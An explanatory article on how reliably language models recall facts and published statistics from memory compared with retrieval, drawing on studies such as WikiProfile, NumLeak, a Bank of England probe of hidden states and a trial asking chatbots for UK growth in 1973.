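# How reliably language models recall facts and statistics from memory, compared with retrieval

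## What does it mean for a language model to answer from memory?

A large language model is a computer program that continues a passage of text by repeatedly computing which fragments are likely to come next and adding one. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and many people now ask them for facts they would once have looked up, such as a date, a capital or a country's growth rate. The answer can come from two sources, and it can look the same on screen in either case. The model can produce it from what it retained from training, which is called parametric knowledge, or memory for short. Alternatively, the system around the model can first fetch some text and give it to the model along with the question, which is called retrieval.

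Published statistics are a hard test of both memory and retrieval because each is a precise number that appears in few documents. It applies to only one period and one definition, and the office that issued it may revise it decades later.

### How text becomes stored facts

A model's parameters are the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine how it turns input into a prediction. They start out random. In pretraining, a training program runs a huge body of text through the model. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* lists public internet material, public and private datasets, and text from other models as training data. At each point the model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one (about 3.5 English characters for Claude, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*). The program then adjusts the parameters so that the model gives the actual next token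 a slightly higher probability. The parameters come to encode facts as a by-product, because favouring "Paris" after "The capital of France is" improves the model's predictions.

A language model does not keep a copy of the text it was trained on. The Russian company Yandex reports in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) that its model of that name has 80 billion parameters and was trained on 17.5 trillion tokens in general pretraining, or roughly 220 tokens per parameter. Such a model has no row for "UK growth, 1973" that somebody could look up or correct.

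Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, tracked how a model learns single facts. They resumed the pretraining of OLMo, an open model whose intermediate states and training text are public, and inserted passages about invented things such as a government of Mars. They inserted some passages ten times word for word, 100 training steps apart, some ten times in different wordings, and some only once. The probability of the right phrase jumped after each insertion, then fell as training continued on other text. On this account, a model retains a fact if it appears often enough for the small gains to exceed the forgetting. Verbatim repeats produced bigger jumps than paraphrases but faded faster, and the two ended at about the same level. A version with 7 billion parameters gained more from each insertion than one with 1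 billion, but more pretraining beforehand made no significant difference.

How often a fact appears in the training text strongly affects whether a model recalls it. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found a correlation of 0.93 between the logarithm of a fact's frequency in the training text and the probability that OLMo recalls it correctly. Common facts might be easier for other reasons too, but *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) found a similar pattern with invented facts planted at controlled rates in small models. Learning rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so going from 10 mentions to 100 helps about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. A model should therefore recall the capital of France more easily than UK growth in the second quarter of 1973, which is a long-tail fact, one that few documents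 mention.

Some facts are never in a model's training text. Yandex's engineers searched for web pages that would help with their test questions and found that only 35 percent were in the model's training text. Filters had removed 24 percent, and the raw collection had never included the other 41 percent. A model may also fail to produce a fact it has stored. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) uses the term "latent knowledge" for facts that a model misses when it always picks the most likely next word but produces under random sampling.

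After pretraining, developers train the model further on examples and human feedback, which turns a model that continues text into an assistant that answers questions. Yandex still treats pretraining as the stage when the model should learn facts, because gaps in its knowledge are hard to fill later with a limited computing budget.

### How an answer comes out, and why it can change

The finished model writes an answer one token at a time. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, take a single step apart. The model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers. From that list it computes a raw score, z, for every token in its vocabulary, which typically holds tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

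p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T), where the sum runs over all tokens j.

T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of token is. The program picks one token at random, weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text.

Suppose a model has written "In the first quarter GDP grew by" and only three tokens can come next, "4", "1" and "0", with invented scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 67, 24 and 9 percent. At 0.5, the probability of "4" rises to 87 percent. If the model samples "1", every later token has to fit a sentence that contains that 1.

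A language model answering from memory produces a number without comparing it with a source. It assigns nearly all the probability to one candidate if it has learned the fact well, but spreads the probability over many plausible digits if it has barely learned it. In the second case it still outputs one of those digits, in the same confident prose.

Sampling is the most obvious reason a model can give different answers to the same question. Answers can still vary when the temperature is set to zero, so that the program always takes the top-scoring token. Computers round when they add, so the order of addition can change the last digits of a sum, which is enough to swap two tokens that are almost tied. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that the order depends on which other requests the server is processing in the same batch. The AI company Thinking Machines addressed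 this problem in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. Lecture slides from UNC Charlotte report that in the company's test, 1,000 identical requests at temperature zero for a text about the physicist Richard Feynman produced 80 different outputs. After a change that fixed the order of addition, all 1,000 outputs were identical. Such a change doesn't correct errors, so if the top-scoring token is wrong, the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

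Some users cannot control the temperature. According to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, the setting has no effect on Claude Opus 4.7. Answers can also vary because of earlier turns in the conversation, a changed web page, or a new version of the product. Hydari and Iqbal keep these causes, which are outside the model, separate from sampling.

### Four ways of answering

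A question can reach the model with nothing attached, or with material from one of three kinds of source.

- Memory alone. The model gets the question and nothing else. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020) named this "closed-book question answering", and tested it on models of up to about 11 billion parameters.
- Web search. The system sends a query to a search engine and places pages, or extracts from them, in the prompt. The search ranking largely decides what the model has to work with.
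- A document in the prompt. A person or a program supplies the text, for instance a statistical release in PDF. There is no search to go wrong, but whoever supplies the document has to pick the right one.
- A query to a database. The model translates the question into a formal request, and the database returns the figure. StatGPT, a chatbot from the International Monetary Fund and the software company EPAM Systems, works this way, as Jaan Nellis and Peter Furness describe in the Market Research Society's *Inaccuracies of Generative AI based Search tools for extracting data* (2025).

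Retrieval includes web search, supplied documents and database queries, and developers often call the technique retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The retrieved material goes into the context window, which is the text the model can take into account at once. *AI Meets Brain* (2025) likens the window to working memory and distinguishes it from both the parameters and the external store. Retrieval doesn't change the parameters, and the model still writes its answer token by token, but it can now use the retrieved material.

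The same model can answer with or without a source, depending on its settings. According to Anthropic's *Models overview*, an organization's administrator can disable web search, so we cannot say whether "Claude" can give a certain figure without knowing which tools were on. Yandex deliberately runs its tests of short factual questions without search and limits them to facts that do not change, while its deployed assistant relies on search for rapidly changing information.

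### Terms for judging an answer

Graders mark each answer as correct, wrong or declined. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) puts UK economic growth in the first quarter of 1973 at 4.9 percent, so "4.9 percent" is correct, "1.7 percent" is wrong, and "I could not find a quarterly figure" is declined. Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly, while accuracy when attempted leaves out declined questions. A model that gets 40 of 100 questions right, gets 40 wrong and declines 20 scores 40 percent on the first measure and 50 percent on the second.

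What a model can recall also depends on its knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page puts that model's cutoff at April 30, 2026, so the growth figure for April to June 2026 cannot be in its memory, because the quarter had not ended. Companies define the cutoff slightly differently. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page gives June 2026 as a "reliable" cutoff, the date through which the model's knowledge is most complete and dependable. Cheaper models may have earlier cutoffs, and the same page gives February 2025 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

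The reference period is the month, quarter or year that a statistic describes, such as January to March 1973 in the example above. The vintage is the edition the figure comes from. ONS's 2018 and 2025 editions differ by 0.1 percentage point for that quarter, and a reader cannot tell from a model's June 2026 cutoff which figure it will reproduce.

### One question, put to a dozen tools

On June 4 and 5, 2025, Nellis and Furness tested chatbots and search tools for the Market Research Society, a British body for the research industry. They asked for the percentage change in UK GDP in each quarter of 1973. They chose a year before the web because they assumed that only a few statistical sites would carry the figures. They asked one question, once or a few times, of products that their makers have since replaced, so the trial illustrates the problem but cannot measure how common it is.

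The table gives the answers in percent. "Correct" here means that all four quarters match ONS's figures.

| Source | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONS, 2025 figures | 4.9 | 0.2 | −0.9 | −0.4 | |
| Llama 3.1 offline, run 1 | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.7 | 0.6 | Wrong |
| Llama 3.1 offline, run 2 | −1.5 | 0.8 | 1.9 | −0.9 | Wrong |
| Llama 3.1 offline, run 3 | −0.8 | 0.4 | −1.5 | 3.6 | Wrong |
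| Llama 3.1 offline, run 4 | −0.7 | 0.5 | −1.9 | 2.8 | Wrong |
| DeepSeek offline | 4 | 3 | 5 | −2 | Example figures only |
| Microsoft Copilot, first try | 5.3 | 0.5 | −0.7 | −0.1 | Wrong |
| Microsoft Copilot, second try | 4.9 | 0.2 | −0.9 | −0.4 | Correct |
| Google Gemini | 4.9 | 0.2 | −0.9 | −0.4 | Correct |
| Google's search-page summary | 9.6 | 6.5 | 5.8 (also 3.4) | 3.7 (also 13.2) | Wrong |
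| ChatGPT, first try | 5.0 | 0.1 | −0.9 | −0.4 | Wrong |
| Perplexity | 1.7 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 0.7 | Wrong |
| DeepSeek online | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.6 | Wrong |
| Duck.ai | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.2 | Wrong |
| Claude | | | | | Declined |
| DuckDuckGo | | | | | Declined |

The Llama rows are the clearest case of memory alone, because Llama, Meta's downloadable model, ran on a local computer without web access. In four runs it produced sixteen figures, all plausible as quarterly growth rates, but none matches ONS's figure for its quarter. Growth in the first quarter was exceptional, at 4.9 percent, yet three of the four runs gave negative growth for that quarter. The runs were not independent, because Nellis and Furness made them in one session without a restart. The model still gave new numbers, even though its earlier answers were in the context window.

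The offline DeepSeek model printed its reasoning, which shows how such numbers can arise. It estimated annual growth at 5 to 6 percent, then divided that among the quarters with phrases like "let's say". The final answer included a warning that the figures were speculative and a recommendation to use official sources. A grader needs a rule for scoring such an answer, because it is neither a plain error nor a plain refusal.

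Tools with web access did better, but their results were erratic. Copilot answered the same prompt wrongly, then correctly. Gemini was right the first time, while the summary on Google's search page was far off, although the correct ONS page was the first result below it. Claude declined to answer even though its first source was the right page, apparently because it had the annual view of the data and not the quarterly one. ChatGPT came very close on its first attempt, but a day later it declined and offered to explain the calculation instead. Nellis said in Research Live's *Generative AI models mostly inaccurate when sourcing statistical data, finds trial* that Google's two tools had come to agree with each other by September.

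He put the errors down mainly to search algorithms that select old pages. This fits ChatGPT, which cited an ONS page whose data end in 2018. That page and the current one have nearly identical addresses and appear to show the same measure, but they differ by 0.1 point in each of the first two quarters of 1973, apparently because ONS revised the series in between. ChatGPT's 5.0 and 0.1 are off by exactly that amount, so its answer may well have been right in all four quarters according to the older page. Old and new editions also coexist elsewhere on the ONS site, where the *Gross Domestic Product* page for year-on-year growth lists a dataset from April 2018 beside others from 2024. But old pages can't explain all the errors, because a 0.1-point revision doesn't account for Perplexity's answer of 1.7 instead of 4.9. A House of Lords page that some of the tools cited gave yet another set of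 figures.

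## Why does a model fail to recall facts it has stored?

The offline Llama model may have given wrong growth rates for 1973 because it never learned the figures in training, or because it stored them but failed to recall them when asked. Fixing the first problem takes more training text or a larger model, but the second might be fixed by rewording the question or having the model do more work before it answers.

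### From the question to the fact

A language model processes its input through a stack of layers (32 in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3). It keeps a list of numbers, called the hidden state, for each token, and each layer updates that list. Within a layer, attention moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network updates each token's hidden state separately.

The standard account of how a model's layers recall facts dates from 2021 to 2023 and comes from work on models far smaller than today's. One of its main results, which Li (2026) recounts in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, is that feed-forward layers behave like key-value memories. A pattern in the hidden state acts as the key, and the layer adds the information that training has tied to that pattern. Researchers also located single facts in these layers and edited them.

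For the sentence "The capital of France is", the account runs as follows.

1. In the early layers, feed-forward networks enrich the subject. The hidden state at "France" takes on many associations, Paris among them.
2. Attention carries the relation, here "capital", to the last token of the sentence, where the model makes its prediction.
3. In later layers, attention at that last token extracts from the enriched subject the attribute that fits the relation, and "Paris" gets the highest score.

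Later work showed that attention layers can store facts too. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained small models without feed-forward networks. These stored as much as ordinary models when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training. When each fact appeared only 100 times, ordinary models stored more than 1.5 times as much.

If this account is roughly right, recall can fail at any step. Enrichment may bring up too little about an obscure subject, or extraction may pick a neighbouring attribute instead of the right one. Statistics seem difficult for both steps. The hidden state for the UK, for example, would have to supply one quarterly growth rate among many that are distinguished only by date.

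### How much room there is

Researchers measure a model's storage in bits, where n bits can distinguish 2ⁿ equally likely possibilities. Li estimates that a founding year takes about nine bits, because roughly 500 years are plausible.

Allen-Zhu and Li invented up to 20 million people and gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and so on. Because the details were random, no model could infer them, and each biography contained a known amount of information, about 47.6 bits excluding the name. They trained models of 1 million to 500 million parameters on these biographies and calculated how much each model had stored from the probabilities it gave to the correct details. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times, almost regardless of the model's shape, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. At 2 bits per parameter,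 a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than the content of English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined.

Estimates of how much a model can store vary with the experiment. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on more and more random strings of tokens until the amount stored stopped rising, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits per parameter from a similar experiment with random labels. The 2-bit figure is the most useful here because it concerns facts that a model can be trained to give when asked.

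Suppose that an international database, such as the World Bank's, holds 15 million values. Twelve bits can distinguish 4,096 values, enough for three significant digits, so storing the whole collection would take roughly 180 million bits, or 90 million parameters at 2 bits per parameter. This is about 0.1 percent of the 80 billion parameters in Yandex's model. If the database held ten times as many values, the share would still be only about 1 percent.

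The calculation doesn't show that a model has room for the database, since the same parameters have to hold everything else it learns. It also assumes 1,000 exposures per value, and an obscure country's figure for one year probably appears in far fewer documents. Allen-Zhu and Li found that when seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk, the capacity for useful facts fell 20-fold if each fact had 100 exposures, but only 1.3-fold if it had 1,000. Even with the 20-fold loss, the database would need only 3.6 billion parameters, so the number of exposures looks like a tighter limit than the number of parameters. Putting a special token at the start of the useful passages, much as a web address marks a Wikipedia page, cut the loss from 20-fold to 2-fold.

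Recall depends on how varied a fact's wording is in the training data, as well as how often the fact appears. Allen-Zhu and Li cite earlier experiments in which every biography appeared in one fixed wording. The models could memorize the text word for word and still answer almost no questions about it. This is worrying for statistics, which often appear in a table that other sites copy unchanged.

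### Testing storage and recall separately

The largest attempt to distinguish facts a model never stored from facts it stored but cannot recall is WikiProfile, a benchmark introduced in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026). The researchers defined storage by what a model can produce so that they could include commercial models, whose parameters outsiders cannot inspect.

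Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out candidate facts from 10,000 Wikipedia pages, wrote the questions and checked them against Google Search. After strict filtering and some manual checks, 2,150 facts remained. Each links two things in the order in which the article mentions them, such as the band Oasis and the Boardwalk club, where it played its first gig. Every fact has ten questions:

- Two test encoding. The model receives the article's text up to the missing name, and either continues it or answers a question about it.
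- Four test knowledge, without the article. Two run forward ("Where did Oasis play their first gig?") and two in reverse ("Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?"). Each direction has one version close to the article's wording and one in conversational English.
- Four are multiple-choice versions of the knowledge questions.

Thirteen models answered each question eight times with thinking and eight times without, which made about 4.5 million answers. "Thinking" means that the model writes out intermediate text before its final answer. If c answers to question q are correct and i are incorrect, the question's grade is

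g(q) = c / (c + i).

A fact counts as encoded if g(q) exceeds 0.5 for at least one of the two encoding questions, and as known if g(q) exceeds 0.5 for all four knowledge questions. The encoding tests always run with thinking turned off, so that the model cannot work out the answer from other facts.

The table gives the share of facts in each state, in percent.

| Model | Not encoded | Encoded, not recalled | Recalled only with thinking | Recalled directly |
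|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6 | 10.9 | 14.9 | 72.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.5 | 11.4 | 12.6 | 73.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5 | 18.1 | 13.0 | 66.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.4 | 26.9 | 19.2 | 45.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.8 | 17.6 | 17.9 | 56.6 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 21.5 | 61.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 14.0 | 19.0 | 20.3 | 43.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.1 | 19.6 | 10.3 | 65.7 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 14.9 | 28.1 | 14.6 | 41.1 |
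| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1 | 31.6 | 8.6 | 36.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 35.3 | 32.8 | 7.4 | 23.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.7 | 28.9 | 3.6 | 10.4 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2 | 13.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The rows fall slightly short of 100 because models sometimes answered correctly, with thinking, about facts that they had failed to reproduce in context.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95 and 98 percent of the facts. Without thinking, they failed to recall 34 and 26 percent, and thinking reduced this to 12 and 11 percent. Most of their errors on WikiProfile therefore involve facts they can reproduce in the right context. For the smallest models in Gemma, Google's downloadable family, most of the facts are missing. GPT-5.2, though newer, encoded and recalled fewer facts than GPT-5.

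### Rare facts, reversed questions and thinking

In the strong models, a fact's rarity affects recall much more than encoding. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. Page views are only a proxy for how often a fact appears in training text. GPT-5 encoded 91 percent of the rare facts and 98 percent of the popular ones. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 53 percent of the rare ones and 78 percent of the popular ones. The same pattern holds for ten of the 13 models. The exceptions are the three smallest Gemma models, which often haven't encoded the rare facts at all.

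Reversed questions cause a smaller loss. GPT-5 answered the forward questions for 83 percent of its encoded facts and the reversed ones for 74 percent. This is a mild form of the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" fails when given B and asked for A. In multiple choice, the gap disappeared or favored the reversed questions, with GPT-5 scoring 86 percent on forward questions and 91 percent on reversed ones. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models store the link in both directions but have trouble recalling it in reverse.

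That conclusion goes further than the evidence. A multiple-choice question includes the name "Oasis" among its options, so a model that has stored only the link from the band to the Boardwalk club can start from the name, recall the club and pick the right option. The result shows that the fact is stored somewhere in the parameters, but not that the model can recall the band when given only the club.

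None of 104 statistical comparisons between questions that copied the article's phrasing and conversational questions showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. A user who gets a wrong answer therefore has little to gain from rewording the question alone, at least for facts like these.

Thinking helps much more. In models trained for it, thinking recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, compared with 5 to 15 percent of those they had not encoded. The gain was largest where direct recall was weakest. GPT-5 gained 26 points on rare facts and 16 on popular ones, and its gap between forward and reversed questions shrank from 9 points to 2. Calderon and colleagues take this as a sign that thinking mostly helps models recall stored facts, since their questions don't require multi-step deduction. They acknowledge that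 inference could explain part of the pattern, because a model that lacks a fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer it.

### How far WikiProfile's result carries

The two tests differ in strictness, which widens the gap between them. If a model had a 90 percent chance of passing each question, with or without the article, and its results were independent, it would pass at least one of the two encoding questions for 99 percent of facts, but all four knowledge questions for only 66 percent. Those numbers are close to the real ones, even though this hypothetical model has no special trouble with recall. Real results on four questions about the same fact are hardly independent, so strictness can't explain the whole gap, but it is a reason to be careful with the headline figure.

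The forward questions alone are a better guide to everyday use. GPT-5 failed them for 17 percent of the facts it had encoded, and Gemini 3 Pro for 13 percent. Those rates are high for facts that the models can complete in context. Calderon and colleagues also varied the pass mark. Even at 0.99, the strongest models encoded nearly all the facts but failed to recall a substantial part of them.

These findings may not apply to statistics. The facts come from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to favour as training text. The filters removed anything that changes over time or has more than one defensible answer, the properties that make statistics difficult. Only 2.8 percent of the answers are numbers and 5.2 percent are dates.

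The grading is also too loose for some statistics. One question asks roughly how many iPhone 11s had sold by March 2022, and the reference answer is 159.2 million. A model answered "approximately 160 million". The main grader accepted this, a second grader based on GPT-5 rejected it, and Calderon and colleagues agree with the main grader. Such rounding is reasonable for phone sales, but it would also allow an answer of 5 percent when the correct growth rate is 4.9 percent. The grade g(q) also leaves out non-answers, so a model could decline seven times, answer correctly once and pass. This matters little here, because partial answers and non-answers together made up less than 5 percent of responses.

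### A law of size and frequency

In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) tested how well a model's size and a topic's popularity predict the quality of the model's answers, without separating stored facts from missing ones. They had 38 models each list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, ranging from climate change, with about 1.2 million publications, to the prevention of school dropout in rural areas, with 32. An automated service compared the references' titles, authors, years and other details with the real records. Each reference's score was the product of two ratings between 0 and 1, one for authenticity and one for relevance.

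For the main analysis they used 16 models from four families, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The scores followed an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀P + 0.46 log₁₀S − 5.19), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

P is the number of parameters in billions, and S is the number of publications on the topic, which stands in for how often the topic appears in training text. According to the formula, a model with 8 billion parameters scores about 0.25 on a topic with a million publications. A model with 70 billion parameters gets the same score on a topic with a thousand. A model with 405 billion parameters scores 0.81 on the first topic and 0.51 on the second. The formula explains 60 percent of the variation, and size alone explains 42 percent.

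The proposed explanation is interference. A model represents far more concepts than its hidden states have independent directions, so the representations overlap, and recalling one concept also activates others. Recall succeeds when a concept's signal is stronger than this noise. Frequent exposure strengthens the signal, and a larger model has less noise because it has more directions. Smith and colleagues present this explanation as a motivation for the formula and say that the data could also fit other explanations.

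The weakest models reused the same titles or author names. Eight of the nine political science references from Llama 3.2 1B were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years, and Qwen3 8B cited an author named Smith in all 24 topics. Models in the middle of the range often recalled a real paper but got some of its details wrong. Larger models also recalled less famous work. The papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for Llama 3.1 405B.

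The study covers only references, and the models could select which ones to give, so the results could be skewed towards the papers they recall best. Smith and colleagues state that they have not tested numerical quantities. One of them co-founded the checking service, but the others compared it with human judgements and found that it never passed a fabricated reference as real.

Li found a similar effect of size in a larger set of 93 downloadable models, which had between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. On 1,400 questions in seven grades of obscurity, accuracy rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of the parameter count. A model's release date made no detectable difference. Small models have become much better at reasoning, but apparently they don't hold more facts for their size.

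A bigger model may recall more rare facts because it needs fewer encounters to learn them. In the experiment by Chang and colleagues, the larger model gained more from each exposure to a few invented facts, long before either model could have run out of room for them. Li argues that the limit is storage capacity, but bigger models' better recall doesn't prove this.

### Economic figures in the hidden states

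The evidence closest to official statistics comes from the Bank of England. In *Revealing economic facts*, Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025) tested open models on figures for US counties, European regions and districts, and listed US companies. They gave each model the start of a sentence, such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was", and recorded the number that came next. They also took the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, a list of 4,096 numbers in Llama 3 8B, and trained a linear regression to estimate the true figure from it. For the counties, they trained the regression on some states and tested it on others.

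The table shows the rank correlation between each method's ordering of the places or firms and the true order, for Llama 3 8B. A correlation of 1 means the two orders match exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Statistic | Model's stated figure | Regression on hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Population, US counties | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Unemployment rate, US counties | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Income per person, US counties | 0.61 | 0.73 |
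| Mortgages 90 or more days overdue, US counties | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| Businesses per 100,000 people, US counties | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Total assets, US firms | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Unemployment rate, EU regions | 0.88 | 0.75 |

The model's own answers were about as accurate as the regression on its hidden states, or more so, for common statistics, but much less accurate for uncommon ones. For business density, the model's stated figures were almost useless, although its hidden states contained enough information to rank the counties fairly well. The regression often needed only a few dozen known values to outperform the stated figures. It worked best on the 25th of the 32 layers and clearly worse on the fifth, the earliest layer Buckmann and colleagues tried. This fits the older account, in which information reaches the last token only after the early layers.

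Buckmann and colleagues attribute this result to the model's general knowledge about places and firms, from which one can estimate a statistic that the model may never have seen. The result therefore need not mean that the model had stored the business figures and failed to state them. If the hidden state reflects that a county is rural, wealthy or full of tourists, a regression can learn how those traits relate to business density. The regression is also trained on real values, which the model does not get when it answers a question.

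Two findings support this reading. The regression never reproduced exact values, whereas the model's own answers matched the population of many large counties exactly. And when Buckmann and colleagues trained a small neural network on all but one of the statistics and tested it on the last, its estimates were usually less accurate than the model's own answers. If the hidden states contained the right number in a readable form, the network should have worked on the new statistic too.

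Thinking was also less useful here than on WikiProfile. Buckmann and colleagues compared Qwen 2.5 32B with QwQ-32B, a version trained to reason before it answers. The reasoning model wrote a median of 1,767 tokens per answer, compared with 8 for the ordinary model. It did better on some statistics, mainly the three county measures on which the ordinary model was worst, but the improvement wasn't consistent. Asked about overdue mortgages in a New Jersey county, it started from a partly recalled national average and adjusted it for the county's economic troubles. This resembles the offline DeepSeek answer in the 1973 trial. Such reasoning can produce a sensible estimate, but it cannot recover a published figure that the model doesn't recall.

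### Whether the accounts agree

All of these studies suggest that exposure during training is a main reason models recall some facts and not others, and that most failures involve uncommon facts. Smith and colleagues attribute these failures to a signal that is too weak, while Calderon and colleagues argue that the model has stored the fact but can't access it.

These could be two descriptions of the same state. A model might store a fact too weakly to answer a short question about it, but still produce the fact when given a whole paragraph of the original article leading up to it. WikiProfile would count that fact as encoded but not recalled, while a test that supplies only a topic would record a failure. On this view, storage is a matter of degree, and "encoded" means stored strongly enough for the model to produce the fact with a lot of help.

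In *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, a later summary of the WikiProfile study, Calderon and Yona (2026) suggest that further gains may come less from scaling up models or data than from better use of what models already store. Yet the WikiProfile figures show recall improving with size, as the interference account would predict. Gemma 3 1B directly recalled about 6 percent of the facts it had encoded, the 4B version 24 percent, the 12B version 37 percent and the 27B version 47 percent. Thinking supports their view more strongly, because it recovers facts without any change to the parameters.

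WikiProfile and the Bank of England's result both show that a model's answers can understate the information it contains, but WikiProfile recovers specific facts, while the Bank's regression recovers estimates. WikiProfile's figure of 95 to 98 percent therefore does not show that a strong model has stored nearly every published statistic. A county's business density, or UK growth in one quarter of 1973, may well be missing. WikiProfile's completion test could show whether a model has stored the figures in a given series, by giving it a statistical release up to the number being tested and checking whether it continues with the right one.

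## How accurately do models recall government statistics and other published numbers?

Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi (2024) suggest in *WorldBench* that models may find numbers hard to recall partly because many sequences of digits are reasonably likely to appear in text, while the choice of words is much narrower. Hardly any word but "Paris" fits after "The capital of France is", whereas any figure from about 3 to 10 percent reads well after "US unemployment in March 1994 was", and only one of them is right. A small slip can also produce a large error. One answer they examined was wrong by almost exactly a factor of ten, which can take as little as one extra digit. Other wrong figures are easy to miss because they look plausible, like many in the trial on UK growth in 1973.

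A model's measured accuracy also depends on how researchers score its answers, and the same answers can score very well on one measure and poorly on another. Some researchers check whether the model gives the published value or comes within a fixed margin of it, while others check only the direction of change or how closely the answers follow the whole series.

### A near-perfect correlation with many wrong values

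Kotawala (2026), in *NumLeak*, asked models for monthly values of published series without giving them any tools, search or documents. The main series, from the economist Kenneth French's online data library, was the return on the US stock market minus the return on Treasury bills. Each prompt named the series and the month and asked for only a signed percentage. For each model, Kotawala drew three random samples of 40 months from July 1963 to December 2022.

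| Model | Correlation with the true series | Right sign, % | Within 0.25 points, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.99 | 97 | 60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.97 | 94 | 35 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.94 | 89 | 48 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.57 | 73 | 12 |

Opus's answers follow the true series almost perfectly, but four in ten are off by more than a quarter of a point. The ranking of models also depends on the measure, since Sonnet has a higher correlation than GPT-5.4 but fewer answers close to the published value.

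An invented example shows how this can happen. All figures are in percent.

| Month | True return | Model's answer | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −8.0 | −8.1 | −0.1 |
| B | −2.0 | −2.9 | −0.9 |
| C | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| D | 4.0 | 4.8 | +0.8 |
| E | 10.0 | 10.2 | +0.2 |

The correlation between the two columns of returns is 0.997, but only three of the five answers are within 0.25 points. The answers for months B and D are off by nearly a point.

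Correlation is so forgiving here because it weighs the errors against the spread of the series. If the errors are unrelated to the true values, then

r = 1 / √(1 + s²/σ²),

where s is the standard deviation of the errors and σ that of the true series. Monthly stock returns have a standard deviation of about 4.5 points, so a model can have errors with a standard deviation of 0.64 points and still reach a correlation of 0.99. If errors of that size followed a bell curve, only about a third of the answers would fall within 0.25 points. Opus managed 60 percent, so its answers are probably a mixture of values it recalls almost exactly and others it misses by a wide margin.

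Results from a sample of 40 months can also be unreliable. GPT-5.4's correlation was 0.70 in an earlier sample of that size and 0.94 over three later samples combined, while Haiku's ranged from 0.24 to 0.74. Several of Kotawala's other results come from a single sample, so small differences between them mean little. Anthropic and OpenAI have released newer models since, which may recall more.

### Famous series and their neighbours

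French's library also holds related series for the same months. One is the return on small companies minus the return on large ones, and others compare companies by their price, profitability, investment or recent performance. Kotawala found that accuracy varied widely across the series, whereas a model that simply produced plausible stock returns should do about equally well on all of them. The table gives the percentage of answers within 0.25 points and also covers two well-known stock indices.

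| Model | S&P 500 | Nasdaq Composite | Market minus Treasury bills | Five sister series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100 | 88 | 60 | 3 to 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85 | 63 | 35 | 0 to 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63 | 23 | 48 | 0 to 15 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38 | 8 | 12 | 0 to 10 |

Opus got all 40 S&P 500 months right, most likely because newspapers and websites repeat the index far more often than the market series. The two have a correlation of 0.99, so their numbers should otherwise be about equally hard to memorize. The sister series are just as public as the market series, but few people outside finance research quote them. Opus's correlation on the small-company series was 0.75 over three samples, so it retains some information about them, but too little to help someone who needs the figure.

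Age matters too. For 30 months between 1926 and 1965, Opus's correlation on the market series fell to 0.50 and Sonnet's to 0.31.

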